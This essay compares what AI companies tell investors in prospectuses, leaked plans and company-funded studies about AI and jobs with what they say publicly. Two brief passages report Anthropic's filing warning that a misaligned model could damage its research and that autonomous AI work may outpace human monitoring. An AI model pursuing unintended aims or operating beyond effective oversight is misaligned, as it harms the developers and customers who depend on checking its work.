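Three frontier developers prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its prospectus in May and listed in June. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that a version leaked in September. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, amended the filing on November 2, and began trading on November 19. OpenAI announced a confidential submission on June 8 but has not published a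 prospectus. Parekh (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* in late October that people now expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

### Why a prospectus is harder to fake than a podcast

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, or leaves out something they needed to know. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company writes in its prospectus that AI does 60 percent of its programming when its own records show 20 percent, and the shares fall once the truth comes out, the buyers have a good case. If the chief executive of a listed company makes the same claim on a podcast, shareholders generally have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

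The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that Anthropic used to risk unusually little by warning about human extinction, because the warnings helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer, whereas risk factors in a prospectus are legal statements about what management believes could go wrong. The same reasoning applies to jobs. A company risks little by forecasting unemployment in an interview, but more by making a factual claim in a prospectus about how much work AI does.

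The liability has limits, though. Courts don't treat a sincere opinion as false just because it proves wrong, which is one reason companies often begin sentences with "we believe". Regulators also don't check the claims for investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

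Risk factors have a different problem, which is that lawyers list nearly everything. A company may face an expensive lawsuit if it leaves out a danger that later arises, while including an unnecessary one only adds a paragraph. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). US rules require a short summary when the risk factors run past 15 pages, and Anthropic's take up more than 90 of the filing's 335 pages.

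The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the word counts of several technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's was the longest at 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. But the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a danger to humanity, had 50,400.

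Outside law firms also help write these sections, so they are a risky guide to a chief executive's private views. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named the firms working for Anthropic and OpenAI and offered its own mock risk factors, starting with no guarantee that the products won't bring down civilization. The joke works because the standard language of risk factors can make any danger sound routine, however large.

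Internal documents usually weren't written to impress the public, and their writers had practical reasons to be accurate. But whoever leaks a document chooses which one, and often which page, the public sees. A plan may come from one team that wanted a bigger budget, and a message between colleagues may have been a joke.

### How Anthropic describes AI to investors

Near the start of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that "intelligence is something humans can build". It says the ability to "reason, analyze, synthesize, decide, and create" can now be produced at scale and used on demand. It also says it believes AI will rapidly transform every sector of the world economy, more than industrialization or electricity did (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

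Those five verbs describe fairly well what a lawyer, an accountant or a manager does. Dario Amodei made essentially the same claim in January 2026, when he called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Industrialization moved most of the American workforce off farms, so an investor who took the comparison with industrialization literally would expect an even larger upheaval in how people earn a living. But "transform" is conveniently neutral, since it could mean that an accountant serves twice as many clients or that her firm no longer needs her.

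In the same opening, Anthropic writes that well-managed AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Amodei described a similar scenario to Axios in May 2025, with cancer cured and the economy growing at 10 percent a year, but also with 20 percent of people out of work. The passage for investors does not mention unemployment.

Anthropic comes closer to discussing jobs in a warning about inequality. It writes that AI deployed at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and thereby harm society, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This fits the fourth claim an executive can make about AI and jobs, a fall in labor's share of income. But wealth can also become more concentrated while workers keep their share, for instance if a few companies take the profits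 that many companies used to earn.

Anthropic's most concrete statement about automation concerns its own staff. It says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It mentions this to warn that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) could damage the work. The claim describes the present, so the "we believe" defense doesn't help much if it is false. The claim also supports what Amodei had written about his engineers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic employs fewer people because of automation. A company whose revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year, according to Parekh's figures for the first half of 2026, could automate most of its programming and still need more programmers.

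After a close reading of the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If he is right, AI research is the occupation Anthropic most urgently wants to automate. He also thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down the danger of extinction "quite a lot". The opening passage treats unemployment in much the same way.

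In another risk factor, Anthropic warns that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed what human reviewers can monitor, Mills reports. This bears on executives' frequent reassurance that people will move from doing the work to directing and checking it. A customer could respond by hiring more reviewers or slowing the AI down, but it could also stop checking most of the output, in which case the checking jobs wouldn't appear.

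| Subject | Amodei's essays and interviews | Anthropic's prospectus | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of AI's abilities | A general substitute for human labor | AI can reason, analyze, decide and create on demand | Same idea; the investors' version doesn't call it a substitute |
| Size of the change | Faster and broader than earlier technologies | Greater than industrialization or the internet | They agree |
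| Automation at Anthropic | AI writes all or almost all of some engineers' code | Models write a large and growing share of the code | They agree, though the prospectus is less specific |
| Growth and unemployment | 10 percent growth, with 20 percent of people out of work | Much faster growth | The opening leaves out the second half |
| Inequality | An unemployed or badly paid "underclass" | Power and wealth may become concentrated | Softer; it describes the winners |

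### Job loss as a cost to Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO filing includes job displacement among its risks, but Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that it covers AI's risks to shareholders and not to everyone else. In Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, he writes that job displacement, rogue agents and other harms all appear "as they might become a cost to Anthropic".

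If a paralegal loses her job because her firm bought Claude and she can't pay her rent, that is a risk to Anthropic's shareholders only if she sues, or if enough people like her vote for a tax on AI or pressure employers to stop buying it. The risk to shareholders therefore depends more on how many unemployed people blame Anthropic than on how many there are.

A tax of this kind would be expensive. In May 2025, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Parekh reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. If all the revenue came from the use of its models, the tax would have taken about $348 million, or more than a third of that profit.

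In August, well before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from potential investors, and that the prospectus would acknowledge how fearful and upset people are about AI. The filed version also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk factor, according to Nolan. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer for that paralegal, for example, could quote Amodei on entry-level jobs. His warnings now carry legal risk, which is one possible reason for a listed company to soften its message.

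Chakravorti's description of the filing is fair, but as a complaint about a prospectus it asks for something the document was never meant to do. The law requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment. He accepts this, and proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm to others. (He has a model to offer. With Oxfam he has built a register of 103 AI risks, which records who bore the cost of each.)

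He also found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in people who let software do the hard part. One of his examples is a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. Workers like this keep their jobs, so they aren't counted as displaced, but they may be easier to replace later.

The proposal has more force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic explains that this status requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the best interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", who would seem to include people who lose work to Claude. Those people have little power to enforce this duty, because Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue. But Delaware also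 requires a regular statement on how the company has served the people it affects, so Anthropic already has an obvious place to report on displaced workers.

### What a $30 trillion market is made of

Companies going public usually estimate their total addressable market (TAM), the revenue they could earn in a year if they had every possible customer. No company expects to earn that much. Companies use the estimate to show investors how much room they have to grow, and bankers have some freedom in deciding what to include in it.

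| Company | Claimed market | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2019 | $6 trillion | Every mile people travel by private car or public transport |
| SpaceX, May 2026 | $28.5 trillion | $26.5 trillion for AI, the rest for its other businesses |
| Anthropic, as reported in August 2026 | More than $30 trillion | All the work AI models could complete |

The Anthropic figure comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal two months before the public filing, so the company had time to change or drop it. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that Anthropic reached the figure by counting human labor rather than software spending. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that when a product replaces people's work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

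Software spending alone couldn't produce a $30 trillion market. That is more than twelve times the combined revenue last year of the 191 technology companies in a broad index of US shares, which Dina reports was $2.4 trillion. It is also about two and a half times what all US workers earned in 2024. If workers worldwide receive about half of everything produced, they earn something like $60 trillion a year, twice the size of that market.

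The same arithmetic applies to SpaceX. AI makes up 93 percent of its claimed market, which leaves $2 trillion for rockets, satellite internet and everything else. The AI part is eleven times the revenue of those 191 companies. Current spending on technology can hardly account for it, so most of it has to come from work people are paid for today or from things nobody buys yet. Readers can't tell from the total how much comes from each.

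If the $26.5 trillion is mostly wages, workers would stop receiving that money, and somebody would have to give it back to them to fulfill Elon Musk's promise of a universal high income. Paying every American adult $50,000 a year would cost $12.5 trillion, nearly half of the market opportunity that SpaceX has described to its shareholders.

The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, doesn't think it is sensible to measure an AI company's market by the wages it could replace. In *AI will be massively deflationary*, geohot (2026) imagines a tractor that replaces a team of people digging holes. Investors at first assume that the tractor makers will collect what the diggers used to earn. To use invented numbers, suppose ten diggers cost $2,000 a day, and one driver with a tractor could do the same work for $300. If only one firm makes tractors, it can charge almost the full $2,000. Once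 several firms compete, the price falls toward $300, and the customer keeps the other $1,700.

In that example, the market for digging shrinks by 85 percent unless demand for holes rises sharply. The investors have badly overestimated the tractor business, but at least nine of the ten diggers still lose their jobs. An AI company's TAM can therefore be an absurd forecast of revenue and still be a plausible measure of how much human work is at stake.

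Like exposure, it covers what AI could do and isn't a forecast of job losses. It leaves out what customers would accept and how much more they might buy at a lower price. For example, a bank could pay Anthropic for Claude and use it to take on twice as many clients with the same staff.

This contrasts awkwardly with what Anthropic tells the public. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the company always tries to help customers find new revenue and do more with the staff they have. If the August report is right, it was also preparing to ask investors to value it by the cost of those staff. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effect on the labor market, admits the tension. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said in a TIME investigation that the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarized. Saying so on the record counts in the company's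 favor, but the two messages are still hard to reconcile.

### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so outsiders can't compare it with Sam Altman's promise of better jobs. The public may not have long to read it once it is released. A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its road show starts, the meetings where it pitches its shares, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus was public for 24 days before trading began.

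OpenAI also gave investors a document about its risks in March 2026. Such a document is weaker evidence than a prospectus with the same wording. Investors who buy shares privately can sue for fraud, but they generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them. A company can also tell a small group of professionals things it wouldn't print for everyone.

In an older public warning, OpenAI told investors in its for-profit company that it would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning doesn't mention jobs, but if OpenAI couldn't say what role money would play, it could hardly have known what role wages would play. That uncertainty fits poorly with Altman's promise to the Senate in 2023 that there would be far greater jobs.

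### Amazon's warehouse plan

The most detailed leak about jobs concerns Amazon's warehouses. In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal strategy documents from the company's automation team. The team expected robots to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item it handled. Executives had told the board they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would mean more than 600,000 fewer hires. The team's long-term goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.

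Amazon's plan can succeed without anyone losing a job. The company had about 1.2 million US workers. If it still has 1.2 million in 2033, it can truthfully say that automation caused no net job loss, although it would have employed about 1.8 million without the robots. A count of layoffs would not include the 600,000 jobs it never filled.

The documents also discussed replacing the words "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that collaborates with people. They discussed building Amazon's image as a good corporate citizen through greater participation in community events such as parades and toy drives. Executives' public statements rarely come with such clear evidence that the wording was chosen for its effect.

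Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one group's view and didn't represent its overall hiring strategy. It denied telling executives to avoid certain words and said its community work was unrelated to automation. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, said Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

This reply is partly convincing. A robotics team that wants money from the board has a strong reason to promise large savings, and companies often miss such targets. Considering a word is also different from ordering people to use it. But the holiday hiring is irrelevant, because the number of seasonal jobs in 2025 doesn't show how many permanent ones there will be in 2033. Amazon also declined to say how many of the 250,000 jobs would be permanent.

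These plans, which the public learned about from a newspaper, are separate from the June 2025 memo in which Andy Jassy announced that he expected a smaller corporate workforce. Together, the plans and the memo suggest that Amazon wanted to sell far more with fewer office workers and without adding warehouse workers.

### Pitch decks, old messages and court exhibits

Anthropic told investors about automation two years before Amodei warned the public about it. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck Anthropic was using to raise as much as $5 billion. The deck said that the company's future models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

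The deck helps in assessing the charge that Amodei's 2025 warning was an advertisement. It seems unlikely that he invented the forecast that year to get attention, since Anthropic had already based a fundraising pitch on a similar one. But the pitch presented automation only as a reason to invest, and two years later the public was warned about the same event as a danger.

An even older message came out in November 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei, while at OpenAI, had written about immersive games for people without work. He left OpenAI in 2020, so he was thinking about life after jobs before Anthropic existed or had anything to sell. One remark to colleagues isn't enough to tell whether he meant it as a proposal, a worry or a passing thought, so it doesn't establish that he planned to keep the unemployed quiet with entertainment.

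Amodei's public writing is similar. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that people can find meaning in things with no economic value, and gave his own video games, swimming and walks as examples. Altman had wondered in 2016 whether people on a basic income would play video games all day, but Amodei was describing what he did while he also had a job.

Court cases have produced relatively little about work. The most relevant exhibit, from the US government's antitrust case against Google over its search engine, is a partly redacted OpenAI strategy document from late 2024. It sets out plans for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that could help with any task that a "smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do".

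That describes a remote office worker well. The verb is still "help", as it was in Microsoft's promises about Copilot, and the document is a product plan, not a forecast of employment. But Altman had told senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was good at doing tasks, not jobs, and that distinction is much harder to draw if a product can help with every task that a capable person does at a computer.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018. They are mostly about who would control AGI and who would pay for the computers. Lawyers chose the emails to help win a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so they are poor evidence of how often the founders discussed AI's effect on jobs.

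## What does company-funded research on jobs find, and can it be trusted?

Economists at OpenAI and Anthropic have found that people use AI for a wide range of work, but that this hadn't visibly raised US unemployment by mid-2026. Anthropic's studies also suggest that some employers are hiring fewer people, especially beginners. The companies' conclusions about jobs are much less certain than their figures on how people use their products, and outsiders don't know which results the companies chose not to publish.

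### From ratings to graded work

*GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 exposure study, used ratings of tasks rather than observations of people at work. Human raters and GPT-4 scored tasks listed in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. The raters assumed a model that could read only 2,000 words at once and knew nothing about recent events.

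Those ratings are badly out of date, but OpenAI and Anthropic both still used them in 2026, so any mistakes in the ratings carry over into both companies' research. For example, the raters gave the top score to authorizing drug refills. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) agreed that a model could speed this up in theory, but they had never observed Claude doing it.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a practical test called GDPval. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results in which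 a competitor's model came first. By March 2026, it was also using the test as advertising, citing a score of 83 percent for its own GPT-5.4 in a product announcement.

GDPval measures what AI can do when it gets complete instructions and all the necessary files. In practice, an accountant's client is more likely to send incomplete or outdated records, and an employer also needs someone to notice when the AI's work isn't good enough. The test therefore can't show how many accountants a firm would employ.

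### What companies learn from chat logs

In a July 2025 study called *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot to the activities that make up each occupation. They scored each occupation by how much of its work people brought to the chatbot and how well the chatbot helped. Interpreters and translators scored highest, followed by historians and passenger attendants.

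News outlets turned this ranking into lists of endangered jobs, although Tomlinson and colleagues had warned against this because their data don't cover what businesses do next. For example, people ask chatbots the same travel questions they might ask a passenger attendant, but a chatbot can't help passengers evacuate a ship during a fire.

Anthropic has run a larger project since February 2025, the Economic Index, which sorts Claude conversations by O*NET task. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that the January 2026 edition drew on 2 million conversations. Anthropic (2026) had Claude grade its own work by answering questions about the anonymized transcripts, such as how complex a task was and whether Claude succeeded.

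Some of the January results were unflattering. Anthropic found that people use Claude for tasks that require more education than the average task in the economy. If AI took over those tasks, the work left for people would require less skill on average, though the effect would vary by occupation.

Chat logs also don't show what happens to anyone besides the user. At a Harvard forum in September, the economist Jason Furman asked Anthropic's Peter McCrory whether an AI model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

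Researchers who assign each conversation to an occupation by its subject also can't tell whether the user works in that occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 43.5 percent of those about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. If many of the people asking ChatGPT to review a contract aren't lawyers, their messages reveal little about how far lawyers have automated their work. They could even mean that fewer people are hiring lawyers.

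### Looking for unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory checked whether workers were losing their jobs in the occupations where people use Claude most. They counted a task as covered only if a model could in theory speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that people handed over completely and half weight to tasks where Claude only helped. Coverage was 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

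They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers with no exposure. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes unemployment equally in both groups. If unemployment rises from 3.0 to 3.7 percent among exposed workers and from 5.0 to 5.5 percent among the others, the estimated effect of exposure is 0.7 minus 0.5, or 0.2 percentage points.

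The actual effect since ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from zero. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reported a similar result using a different measure of exposure. But Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that they could detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more. The most exposed quarter of the US labor force is about 42 million people, so roughly 400,000 of them could lose their jobs without it showing up clearly in the study.

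The method would also miss a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in every occupation, because the two groups wouldn't diverge. It would score an occupation too low if employers automated it mainly with another company's models, because the usage data come only from Claude. Brookings also warns that exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic.

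The survey's most important gap is new graduates, because it often lists no occupation for people who have never had a job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked separately at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. In exposed occupations, the rate was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a "just barely statistically significant" result. They found no such drop among older workers.

### McCrory's July essay

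In July 2026, McCrory brought together 18 months of Anthropic's research in an essay on X. He saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, 2026). There were slightly more job openings than unemployed people, and newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. Job postings for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025 and growing faster than the average for other jobs, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

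McCrory estimated that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. He attributed the calm labor market partly to bottlenecks. Programmers using coding agents produced 10 to 20 times as many lines of code, but software releases rose only 30 percent and people didn't use the applications any more than before. Somebody still had to test the code and decide what was worth building.

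He also pointed out that Claude doesn't do all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET. That is true but not very reassuring, since employers can cut jobs without automating anyone's whole role. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes another argument of his, that people have more successful interactions with Claude after six months of use, which we wouldn't expect if AI were good enough on its own. This could partly be a selection effect. People who got nothing out of Claude probably gave up, so those still using it after six months would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

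McCrory's forecast is clearer than most of the executives'. He didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year's time, "at least not because of AI". The forecast can be checked in July 2027, but a rise in unemployment wouldn't necessarily disprove it, because it covers only unemployment caused by AI. 新智元 suggests two better tests: whether unemployment in exposed jobs starts to diverge from unemployment elsewhere, and whether expertise becomes less valuable to people working with AI agents.

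McCrory left the longer term open, since AI might start to automate innovation itself. In September, Anthropic published *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US economy in 2030. In the milder scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range, but in those with unprecedented growth, wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers. These results depend on assumptions about AI that the model can't test.

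McCrory's essay appears to contradict his boss, Dario Amodei, but this is weak evidence of his independence because Anthropic could benefit from either conclusion. Finding large job losses would have supported Amodei's warnings, while finding none was convenient for a company that had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus seven weeks earlier.

### Fewer beginners

Anthropic's later studies looked more closely at hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, AI agents that staff worked with interactively did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week just to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy.

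The junior share of hiring can fall even when the number of junior jobs doesn't. If a company goes from hiring 100 technical staff, 30 of them junior, to hiring 300, 45 of them junior, the junior share halves but junior hires rise by half. Anthropic is growing unusually fast, so the same shift could be more painful at a company growing at a more typical pace.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares a title with Microsoft's study, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Companies that buy Claude and agree to talk to its maker aren't typical employers, and interviews can't show how many jobs are missing. But the result fits both the weaker hiring of young workers in the March study and the sequence Amodei and others feared in 2025, in which employers stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. An accurate headline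 about unemployment can therefore miss much of what is happening.

### OpenAI's report and its summary

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), OpenAI's main study of employment that year, sorts 921 occupations into four groups, taking into account what AI can do, whether the work needs a human, and how much demand would grow if the work became cheaper. It puts 18 percent of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Employment may decline in another 24 percent even though people remain necessary, 12 percent could grow, and 46 percent face less immediate change.

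OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models made many of the judgments behind these numbers, including which occupations need a human being and how much more customers would buy if prices fell by 10 percent. Richmond calls the demand estimates rough approximations, but also "largely consistent" with published research. His comparison for teachers doesn't support that very well, since the model's estimated elasticities range from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found 0.72 (minus signs omitted). The usage data come from consumer conversations with ChatGPT, so they miss use by companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software, where much of the automation may take place.

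Richmond found that unemployment had risen by 0.3 percentage points since early 2024 in the jobs at highest risk, but by 0.6 points in those facing less immediate change. He warns that the four job groups aren't forecasts of job losses.

OpenAI also described the study in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), posted on its website under the heading "Global Affairs". The two versions differ in several places.

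| Subject | Report | Web summary |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 percent group | May see "declining employment" | "Likely to reorganize" |
| Software developers | Among the occupations with the most elastic demand | An example of jobs that reorganize |
| Health and care | Demand tends to respond little to lower prices | Some health-care professionals are examples of jobs that could grow |
| ChatGPT use in high-risk jobs | About 3 times that in jobs with less immediate change | About 3 times that in the workforce as a whole |

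The first difference matters most because, according to the report's flowchart, AI is likely to reduce the number of workers needed in both the 18 percent group and the 24 percent group. Together they make up 42 percent of jobs, or about 62 million. That doesn't mean 62 million people will lose their jobs, but it is much less reassuring than the figure in the news, where Morningstar carried a story that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk.

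The web summary's claim that ChatGPT use in high-risk jobs is three times the average also appears to be wrong. In the report, actual use is 23.8 percent of task time in the high-risk group, 22.7 percent in the growing group, 14.9 percent in the reorganizing group and 6.4 percent in the rest. The average across all jobs is about 13.5 percent, so use in high-risk jobs is about 1.8 times the average.

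Some of the changes in OpenAI's summary make AI look worse. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) listed software developers among the jobs that could grow, but the summary puts them in a gloomier group. OpenAI also warns in the summary that AI's effects may appear in entry-level hiring before layoffs. Some of the differences may be due to carelessness, but dropping "declining employment" changed the main message for anyone who read only the summary.

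### The dispute at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four anonymous sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September.

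WIRED reported that Cunningham's parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* turned this into a stronger accusation, that the team was pretty much functioning as an advocacy arm.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research. He argued that OpenAI isn't only a research institution, because it also releases AI and people expect it to take responsibility for the results. That is a good argument for building solutions, but it doesn't justify publishing less research. If OpenAI found that its products were reducing junior hiring, outsiders would need to see the finding to judge its solution.

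OpenAI answered that it had expanded the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024. The company and its critics could both be right, since a team can study more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results. Gizmodo adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job includes managing the company's political reputation. That gives researchers a reason to wonder how Lehane will receive an unwelcome result, though it doesn't prove that he blocked anything.

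Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, had made a similar complaint earlier. He left in October 2024 and said the limits on publishing had "become too much", though he was talking about research in general, not specifically about jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which had included the economic researchers.

The allegation is credible because several people made it and it fits Brundage's earlier account. But Gizmodo's article doesn't identify a withheld study, so readers can't judge how much is missing. Richmond's report shows OpenAI will still publish some uncomfortable numbers, though the report came out four months after WIRED's story, when the company had an extra reason to look open.

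### How a sponsor can influence results

A company can influence research without falsifying anything, for example by choosing the question. Chatterji's team found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo. But a study of time saved doesn't show whether employers will use that time to improve the work or to employ fewer people.

The choice of measure matters just as much. In its July study of ChatGPT messages, OpenAI emphasized that "nearly half" of occupation-specific use crosses job boundaries. The share falls to 16.8 percent when generic work such as summarizing and scheduling is included. In April 2026, Anthropic reported from survey data that people in the most exposed quarter of occupations mentioned a threat to their jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. In June, it reported, also from survey data, that the people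 who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about pay and job security. Both results can be true because one compares occupations and the other compares ways of using Claude, but a writer who cites only one can make Claude's users sound frightened or hopeful.

Delayed publication is harder to spot. For example, a company could finish a study on lost junior jobs in March but publish it in December, after Congress has voted on a bill about AI and jobs. The company wouldn't have suppressed the study, but lawmakers would have voted without seeing the result.

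Journalists, like companies, can distort a careful study when they summarize it. Massenkoff and McCrory described a hypothetical "Great Recession for white-collar workers" to show what their method could detect, and Fortune (2026) put the phrase in its headline. The Decoder titled an article *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, but the shares in the article show that about half of users thought AI could handle at least 30 percent of their work.

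Finally, the companies control the data. Only OpenAI can give a university economist access to ChatGPT logs, and an economist who hopes to use them again has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. In a similar case in labor research, leaked files reported by the Guardian in 2022 showed that Uber had paid academics six-figure sums for research that it then fed to the media.

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Company-sponsored studies were about 27 percent more likely to report favorable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions.

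*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) showed how missing studies can mislead. It compared the results of 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to what journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were reported accurately.

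This evidence applies only partly to AI, because a drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI company may want to impress employers with how much labor its product saves and reassure workers that it saves none. But missing studies are harder to count in AI. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the regulator had a list of every trial, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a list of their finished studies on jobs.

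### Which safeguards help?

Open data lets outsiders check or challenge a company's analysis. Massenkoff and McCrory published their scores for tasks and occupations. Edlich and Slok used Anthropic's data to study 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They found no effect on employment, but they did find weaker wage growth in occupations where people used AI more, which a study of unemployment alone would have missed. Outsiders still have to trust how Anthropic sorted users' conversations, because it can't publish them without violating users' privacy.

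Publishing corrections also helps. TechInformed reported that three days after the March paper came out, Anthropic fixed a chart of young people's job starts that had the labels for the most and least exposed occupations reversed. Readers of the original would have concluded that AI was helping young people get hired.

Outside economists can catch mistakes and resist pressure if they can publish what they find. Massenkoff and McCrory thanked four people for comments, including Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab and Nathan Wilmers. By October, Wilmers was first author on Anthropic's study of its own workforce. This isn't improper, but few people have the right expertise, and those who review a company's research may later work with the company. Reviewers who comment on a draft also can't publish it if the company decides not to.

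Preregistration means publishing the question, the measure and the planned analysis before seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, but the drop suggests that even researchers without a corporate sponsor benefit from preregistration.

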